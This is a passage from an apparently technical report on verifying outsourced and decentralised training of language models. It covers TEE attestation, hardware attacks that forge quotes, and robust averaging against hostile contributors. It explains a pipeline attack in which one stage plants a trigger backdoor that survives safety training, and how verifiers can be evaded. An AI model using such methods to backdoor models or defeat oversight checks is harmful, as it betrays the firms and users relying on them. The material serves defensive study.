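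A host can also pass harmful input to software that has been measured correctly. In BadAML, an attack presented in 2025, the host supplies the tables that describe a virtual machine's hardware. These tables can contain code, which the guest operating system runs with access to the guest's protected memory. Intel's TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but this helps only if the customer knows the correct values.

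### Attesting the data and the result

The start-up report comes before training, so it contains nothing about the documents used or the weights produced. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system adds this information. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the dataset, settings, model architecture, tokenizer and finished weights, as well as the starting model in the case of fine-tuning. The processor signs these hashes together with the name of the operation. The firm could then compare the dataset's hash with its own and confirm that the weights it downloaded came from the attested run.

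Large datasets complicate attestation because they often stay on a disk that the provider controls. If the software hashed the dataset once at the beginning, the provider could swap a document before the training code read it. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time.

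A multiset hash solves this by combining the records in a way that does not depend on their order. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose three records become 5, 7 and 11, and the prime is 101. Their product is 385 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 82. If the provider replaces the second record with one that becomes 8, the product is 440 and the remainder is 36. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and hashes each record with its position in the dataset, so the result changes if the training code requests record 7 and the disk returns record 12.

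The measured training code and its settings, including the seed, determine the order in which the code requests the records. The hash does not fix this order, so the firm should specify the code and settings itself.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time this adds when the dataset stays on disk:

| Operation | Without the extra measurements | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
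| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Hashing a record took about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation. This was small compared with the 311 milliseconds the 8-billion-parameter model needed to train on a record, but large relative to the time needed to prepare one, about 4 milliseconds. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, the software could hash it once, and the extra time for training GPT-2 was negligible.

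Inference overhead follows a different pattern. Answering a single question with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the software had to hash the model first. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. The paper gives the overhead for the single question as 66%, but this is the extra time as a share of the longer total, and the answer took about three times as long as it originally did.

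These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing, because the baseline runs also used a confidential virtual machine. Most of that overhead probably comes from moving data between the CPU and GPU, since the GPU computes on unencrypted data. If so, a job that moves a lot of data for each calculation would slow down more than one that reuses data already on the GPU.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to check that, under their assumptions, a host cannot forge or replay the signed statements. They assume the processor and GPU work correctly, and exclude physical attacks, leaks through side effects such as timing, and denial of service. They leave training across several machines to future work.

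### Checking blocks in an enclave

Not every provider has accelerators with a confidential mode, and running the whole job in a processor's enclave is much too slow. Jin and colleagues tried this with ViT-Large, an image model that is small by current standards. A piece of training that took 6.8 seconds on ordinary hardware took 211 seconds in the enclave, about 31 times as long.

The AFTUNE system trains on ordinary accelerators and uses an enclave only to check parts of the run afterwards. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few updates. During every update, the provider saves the values passed between neighbouring groups of layers. It also saves weights and optimiser states at intervals between groups of updates, and sends hashes of the recorded values to the client.

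The enclave checks a block by loading the recorded values at its edges, repeating the calculation and comparing the results within a tolerance. The output of one group of layers is the input of the next, so neighbouring blocks share an edge. If every block is correct and all the edges match, the whole run is correct. The enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, so the method can handle models that would not fit into its memory.

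If the firm's model has 32 layers and each block covers four layers and 16 updates, the run would have 8 × 625 = 5,000 blocks. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, checking a block of this size took 76 seconds in the enclave, after up to 25 seconds of preparation. At that speed, one enclave could check 50 blocks in a little over an hour, not counting preparation, and several enclaves can work in parallel.

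Fifty blocks are 1% of the total, so a provider that corrupted a single block would escape this check 99% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing blocks to suit the threat. Poisoned text enters through the first group of layers, so the firm could detect it by checking the 625 blocks that contain those layers. But the labels (the correct answers) enter at the end, where the software computes the loss. A provider that changed only the labels could pass this check, so the firm would also have to check the last group of layers.

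Recording the run made training 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% to 28% slower for Qwen3-14B, though larger blocks slowed it less. The records for Llama-3.1-8B took up at least 131 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. If the firm used 16 examples per update, its run would produce about 10 terabytes of records.

Like the later AFTUNE, GOAT (2020) used an enclave to spot-check training on an untrusted GPU. It also limited how far a single update could move the weights, so that an attacker would gain little from one that escaped the checks.

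A client that never receives the weights depends on AFTUNE's enclave, which runs on the provider's server, to report the results accurately. If the provider could forge the enclave's signature, it could report that every block had passed. The firm receives the weights of its open model, so it can avoid this problem by asking for the recorded values and repeating the checks on a machine it controls.

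### TEE.fail and related attacks

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge such signatures (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They built a device that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine and observes the encrypted data passing through. The setup used second-hand equipment and cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack.

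The attack exploits a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same value to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the encryption key and eventually work out some of a program's secrets. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design can protect up to a terabyte.

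Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. Such a key let them sign a quote for any software on any processor, whether or not a TEE was running. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

The attack defeated Nvidia's protection without breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's quote and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU work with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. A dishonest provider could do the same to the firm. The firm would see valid signatures and send its documents and weights to an ordinary server, where the provider could read everything and run any training code.

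Two other attacks had appeared shortly before. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed one of them, Battering RAM. The university says the hardware for the attack cost less than 50 euros.

| Attack | Memory affected | Reported cost | Processor protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, among others |
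| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer type of memory, so it affects the servers that providers are more likely to use for current confidential computing. The forum post about permissionless TEEs estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while an account quoted by Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* gives three minutes and adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A compute provider already controls that kernel on its own servers.

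### What the chip makers have fixed

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attack does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Servers already in use will therefore probably remain vulnerable as long as providers keep them.

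Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different attack, which requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the processor's security component. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates an additional layer of defence.

Software attacks are a separate problem because the provider's staff can carry them out remotely. Fabricked, a 2026 attack, exploits the way AMD processors set up their internal connections at startup. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious host could use it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate without physical access or code running inside the virtual machine.

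AMD treats some software attacks as its responsibility, but not others. It has released fixes for the flaw described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which let a malicious hypervisor interfere with a protected machine's calculations. TDXRay is a set of techniques for observing which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses. According to AMD's *TDXRay*, such leaks are already known and out of scope for AMD's own processors, and software developers should guard against them.

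The firm should therefore accept only current firmware and check again whenever researchers publish a new attack. This reduces the risk from software flaws that the makers have fixed, but not the risk from TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

### Physical custody

Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on a data centre's operator for physical security, even though many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. The firm has this problem, because its provider owns the building, employs the technicians and decides who may open a server. A design that excludes physical attacks from its threat model therefore still makes the trusted compute provider assumption, but only for physical security.

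A trusted execution environment (TEE) still reduces how much the firm must trust the provider. Without one, the firm has to trust every administrator with sufficient rights, as well as the barriers that keep out hackers, other tenants and misbehaving AI agents. A TEE would force most of these to exploit a flaw in the protected software or the chip to attack the training run. The firm must still trust the chip makers, anyone with physical access to the hardware and anyone who can give those people orders. It also still depends on the provider to keep the machines running.

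A provider that wanted to cheat could extract an Intel key from a spare server in a workshop and use it to sign quotes for other machines, so it would not have to attach a device to every server. An inspector who examined the server assigned to the firm might find nothing unusual. The equipment would cost less than a tenth of the firm's $15,000 fee, and far less than the $100,000 that a successful backdoor was worth to the provider in the earlier example.

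The strongest practical argument for still relying on large clouds is that a physical attack inside a guarded site is hard to keep secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and anyone involved might talk. The argument is convincing for a single corrupt technician, but less so for a small provider whose owner has the only keys to the building, or one that prepares the attack on a server kept elsewhere.

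Governments can also obtain access without entering the data centre. In the United States, a national security letter can demand records and forbid the provider from telling its customer. The post's author also suspects, but describes as speculative, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell. If so, a government could combine a chip maker's keys with a provider's control of the network, and better physical security at the data centre would not prevent it.

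### Proof of location and tamper-resistant chips

After TEE.fail, several blockchain networks stopped accepting a valid quote alone and began to check where the hardware was. Chuang and colleagues write that a customer can either require evidence that a processor is in a secure cloud or accept only specific processors it knows are in safe places. Either check would have stopped an outsider from posing as a cloud provider with a forged quote from a home laboratory, provided that the evidence was tied to the specific processor.

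Intel has proposed a standard way to do this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a given identification number, and the customer compares that number with the one in the quote. If the operator resets the processor, the number changes, so old endorsements stop working. When the forum post appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools.

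An endorsement signed by the provider shows a firm which company has the machine, and so whom to blame for tampering. It does not help a firm that suspects the provider, because the provider could have tampered with the machine. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, uses outside human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a particular machine. But somebody has to check each processor individually, and a single visit can't rule out later tampering. The alliance planned continuous monitoring but had not yet put it into operation.

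Tamper-resistant chips would address the cause more directly. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research project, is working on chips that don't store their signing key but regenerate it from tiny physical differences in their silicon. Probing those differences tends to destroy them. Another goal of the project is open designs that outsiders can inspect without damaging the chip. According to the forum post, this hardware will probably take years.

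A reader of the post objected that it first explains why TEEs can't be trusted and then recommends trusting a few large clouds. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that keeping machines in the clouds' data centres prevents that for now, although government orders remain a problem. This is a reasonable answer for a customer worried about hackers or impostors, but it doesn't address the case where the cloud provider is the adversary.

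That customer could have other operators repeat the job, as in the replay methods described earlier, because one honest operator would be enough to reveal a difference. But repeating the job makes the firm's documents less secure. Each additional operator has physical custody of another machine holding them, and any one operator could copy them by breaking its machine's protection.

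## Training spread over machines with different owners

A firm that doesn't want to depend on one provider could divide the training run among machines with different owners, instead of paying several providers to repeat the whole run. Researchers call this decentralised training. Each owner administers its own machines, and no owner has to see the whole run. A dishonest owner controls much less of the run than a sole provider would, but the firm has many more parties to worry about.

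### Two ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each machine holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data. If the firm's batches contain 20 letters, five machines could process four letters each. The machines then combine their updates, usually by averaging, and continue from the same weights.

Pipeline parallelism splits the layers among the machines instead, so a model with 32 layers could have four stages of eight. Each stage passes its results, called activations, to the next. The last stage computes the loss, the gradients travel back through the stages, and each machine updates its own layers. Splitting the layers allows contributors to train a model that is too large for any one of their machines. Many runs combine the two methods, so that several machines hold copies of the same stage and process different examples.

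Data centres use both methods, but home internet connections are far slower than a cluster's network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that exchanging a full set of gradients over such a connection would take tens of minutes per update. Recent projects therefore exchange much less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each contributor made 30 updates alone and then sent a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146.

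### The largest runs and how they screened contributors

| Run | Weights | Training text | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with about eight Nvidia B200 chips or more |
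| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone with a suitable graphics card and connection |

Covenant AI screened the contributors' work rather than the contributors, so nobody had to inspect their machines. Contributors registered on a blockchain, and each trained a full copy of the model on assigned text. A program called a validator tested a sample of the submitted changes by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the loss fell. If a change lowered the loss more on other text than on the assigned text, the validator gave its sender a negative score, because the sender might have copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 contributors submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted 17. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a paper on the compression method, notes that rewards depended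 purely on analysis of the submitted changes.

Pluralis screened machines when they joined and kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. Over 40 days, its run used 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. These machines joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times. A gatekeeper program checked each newcomer's software and assigned the machine to a stage that needed more capacity. Outsiders could hold layers only in the middle five of the seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, did the averaging within each stage, and stored the checkpoints.

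No outside contributor to Pluralis-8B had the complete model, but everyone still depended on Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this run was not fully decentralised, though they hope to eventually remove the central coordinator. Contributors control their own machines, so checking a machine's software when it joins cannot guarantee what it computes afterwards.

These runs produce usable models, but not leading ones. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, scored 65.6% after training in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text.

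### Robust averaging

Suppose five machines in a data-parallel run propose these updates to one weight: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The last machine is either hostile or broken. Averaging them gives −3.2, so one machine has reversed the direction of the update. The median, which is the middle value after sorting, is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the bad machine had sent −2,000.

The median works here because the other four machines have done comparable work. More elaborate rules, such as Krum and Bulyan, compare whole updates instead of one number at a time.

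Lidin and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, which scales each contribution relative to the median size. In the example, this would turn −20 into −1.0, and the mean would be 0.6. The bad machine could still weaken the update but no longer reverse it. The averaging in Pluralis-8B used a mean that gave more weight to machines that had processed more examples. It excluded machines that responded too slowly, but a mean does not resist false values as a median does.

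Robust averaging has limits too. If three of the five machines sent −20, the median would also be −20. Even a hostile minority can shift the median by sending plausible values. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, two hostile machines that both send 0.9 will lower the median from 1.0 to 0.9. Such a small shift might matter if it happened in thousands of updates.

### A layer with no second copy

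Suppose that one machine holds the whole second stage of a pipeline, and its layers should turn an input of 3 into an output of 7. The machine sends 8 instead. The third stage cannot detect the error, because only the second machine has the weights needed to recompute the output. Taking a median is not possible either, because the other stages do different calculations and produce no comparable values.

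Several machines holding the same layers can combine their weights robustly, but their activations differ because each machine processes different examples. Comparing activations directly requires two machines to process the same example. *SENTINEL* calculates that duplicating all the work this way would halve the speed of one of its test runs, from about 13,000 tokens per second to 6,500.

### A backdoor from one stage

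Ersoy and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls one stage can plant a backdoor in the whole model. They split a language model with one billion weights into four stages and fine-tuned it for an ordinary task. The attacker controlled a middle stage, so it saw neither the text entering the model nor the answers, and it could not change the other stages.

Before the run, the attacker used a public copy of the starting model to prepare a corrupted version of its own layers. It then blended the corruption into those layers during training. The backdoor was supposed to make the model answer dangerous requests that contained a trigger.

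The attack reduced safe answers to these requests from 80% to 6%. The starting figure was only 80% because ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the model's safety training. Further safety training after the attack did not reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked in about 60% of cases.

Two of the researchers work at Gensyn, a decentralised-training company. Its article *Backdoor in the Middle* concludes that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security against this attack, since the attack barely affects validation loss. The article also warns that people may wrongly consider a pipeline safe because no single participant sees the whole model.

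The experiment used a small model and one machine per stage, so it does not show how well the attack would work in a run like Pluralis-8B, where averaging with honest copies of the same layers would at least dilute the corruption. The attacker also has to know the starting model and which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues consider it realistic that the attacker would know the starting model, because decentralised fine-tuning generally uses open models, as the firm's job does. An attacker that did not know its stage could prepare for every possible one, with more work. Ersoy and colleagues leave tests with LoRA and possible defences to future work.

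### Checking the signals between stages

*SENTINEL*, also from Pluralis, tries to detect hostile machines without duplicating their work. Its verifiers keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass between stages. Suppose the average for one activation is 1.00 and the stage's machines now send values that average 1.10. If the past counts for 90%, the new average is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 1.01.

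The verifier uses four measures of how far each machine's signal is from the running average, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It sets limits based on the normal spread of these distances. For example, if the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.04 and 0.06 and the median is 0.05, a standard rule allows 0.03 on either side of the median, so a distance of 0.09 would count as a violation. A machine is banned after five violations, or immediately if its signal is wildly wrong. Its violation count falls after 100 steps without a violation.

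False alarms are a particular problem in a pipeline, because an honest machine that receives corrupted activations will usually produce strange ones too. When a verifier detects a bad signal, it therefore alerts the verifiers at later stages so that they don't flag the machines they check.

In its most realistic test, *SENTINEL* used 128 machines on Amazon's cloud to train a language model with 600 million weights. The pipeline had 16 stages of eight machines, and in most stages three of the eight were hostile. Their false signals disrupted the training unless verifiers checked them.

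In other tests with the same share of hostile machines, the verifiers identified 87% to 92% of them, and 8% to 18% of the machines they flagged were honest. With a model of four billion weights, they identified only 69% of the hostile machines. Some manipulated gradients escaped detection completely, but they raised the final loss only from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99.

The method also needs a starting period in which every machine is honest, so that the running averages are reliable. After that, it needs an honest majority at every stage, which is stricter than an honest majority overall. If 128 machines, 32 of them hostile, were randomly assigned to 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage had four or more hostile machines would be over 80%. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of hostile machines in each stage.

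Larger stages make an unlucky draw less likely. For p stages of d machines, *SENTINEL* proves that random assignment gives every stage an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the number of hostile machines b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

With seven stages of 50 machines and ε = 5%, up to 97 of the 350 machines can be hostile, or about 28%. For 16 stages of eight machines, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. The formula also would not apply directly to Pluralis-8B, because the gatekeeper assigned newcomers by need rather than at random.

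### Wearing a backdoor away

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model owner can use this as a defence. The owner sends the whole model to one trainer at a time for a single update. Some trainers are hostile, so their updates compete with honest ones.

The paper describes this competition as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Some states record how far the hostile trainers have got in planting a backdoor, and the others record how far honest updates have got in removing it.

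Suppose half the trainers are hostile and a backdoor takes five hostile updates to plant. If honest updates leave partial progress intact, planting the backdoor takes 10 updates on average. If one honest update erases all the progress, the attackers need five turns in a row, which takes 62 updates on average. If removing the backdoor requires 11 honest updates in a row, removal takes 4,094 updates on average, so in the long run the backdoor would be active more than 98% of the time in both cases. If 90% of the trainers were honest, it would be active between 0.02% and 30% of the time, depending on how much progress honest updates erase.

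Because honest updates alone are unreliable, Seddik and colleagues add checks on a random 10% of updates. The owner rejects any update that fails and makes its trainer less likely to be chosen again. In their experiment, each failure cut the trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth, so a trainer caught ten times would keep about a tenth of its original weight.

They tested the method on a small image classifier with 100 trainers, half of them hostile. The backdoor worked on 99.5% of triggered images when the honest trainers' updates were the only defense, and on 7.2% when the checks were added. The checks increased the running time by about 3%. But the experiment only simulated the detector, assuming it would catch 90% of the bad updates it examined, so the result depends on finding a detector that good.

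As with RTTD, the owner must also keep the end date secret, so that hostile trainers cannot wait until the last few updates to insert the backdoor. Keeping it secret is easier for a firm that runs the schedule itself than for one that orders a fixed number of updates from a single provider.

### Whether these defences cover the pipeline backdoor

Neither method seems suited to stopping the attack of Ersoy and colleagues, and neither paper tests it. In that attack, one machine held an entire stage, so the stage had no honest majority. Even if honest machines held copies of the same layers, the corrupted layers' signals might look normal whenever the trigger was absent. The running average could also adjust to a gradual change. *SENTINEL* proves that undetected machines can do only limited damage to training as measured by the loss, but a backdoored model can have a normal loss. The paper lists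 backdoors among the open threats.

Seddik and colleagues assume that trainers take turns updating the whole model. In the pipeline attack, the hostile machine kept its layers throughout the run, so no honest trainer could correct them. The safety training at the end was a better opportunity to remove the backdoor, but the backdoor often survived it.

Moving stages between owners might increase the effect of honest updates. Rerunning a stage from its recorded inputs should also reveal changes that no declared update produced, but this would require collecting reliable records from machines that may be hostile and repeating the work on another machine.

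### Trusting one provider or a majority

A firm that hires one provider has to trust it completely, whereas a firm that uses robust averaging only needs most contributors to be honest. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest. With one provider, the firm runs a 5% risk that a dishonest party controls the training. With 20 contributors whose honesty is independent, the chance that at least half are dishonest is about one in 90 million. A dishonest minority could still have some influence on the training, but much less than a dishonest sole provider.

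Spreading training over more owners weakens secrecy, as does having several operators repeat a job. With the same 20 contributors, there is a 64% chance that at least one is dishonest and could copy whatever it receives. In data parallelism, every contributor receives the whole model and part of the data. The middle stages of a pipeline receive only activations, but *SENTINEL* warns that participants may be able to infer private data from these. The main training of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B used mostly public web text, so data exposure mattered less than it would for a firm training on confidential documents.

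The figure of one in 90 million also assumes that the 20 contributors are 20 different people or organisations. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers under many identities. If four honest machines send updates of about 1.0 and an attacker registers five accounts that all send −20, the correctly computed median is −20, because the rule treats each account as a separate contributor.

It is hard to tell how many separate owners take part in an open run. Lidin and colleagues used blockchain identifiers to count at least 70 contributors to Covenant-72B. They call this a lower bound because an identifier can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also have held several identifiers, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate owners.

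Organisers can deter fake identities by requiring a deposit or real work from each account. Covenant AI's test on assigned text was meant to stop contributors from submitting the same work twice. If it succeeded, an attacker who wanted 11 of the 20 places in a round would need about 88 B200 chips and scores good enough to be selected. Few individuals could afford that many chips, but a company or government with a data centre could.

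Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved contributors in advance rather than letting anyone register. This makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many people, but the model owner has to trust the organiser to check who controls each machine.
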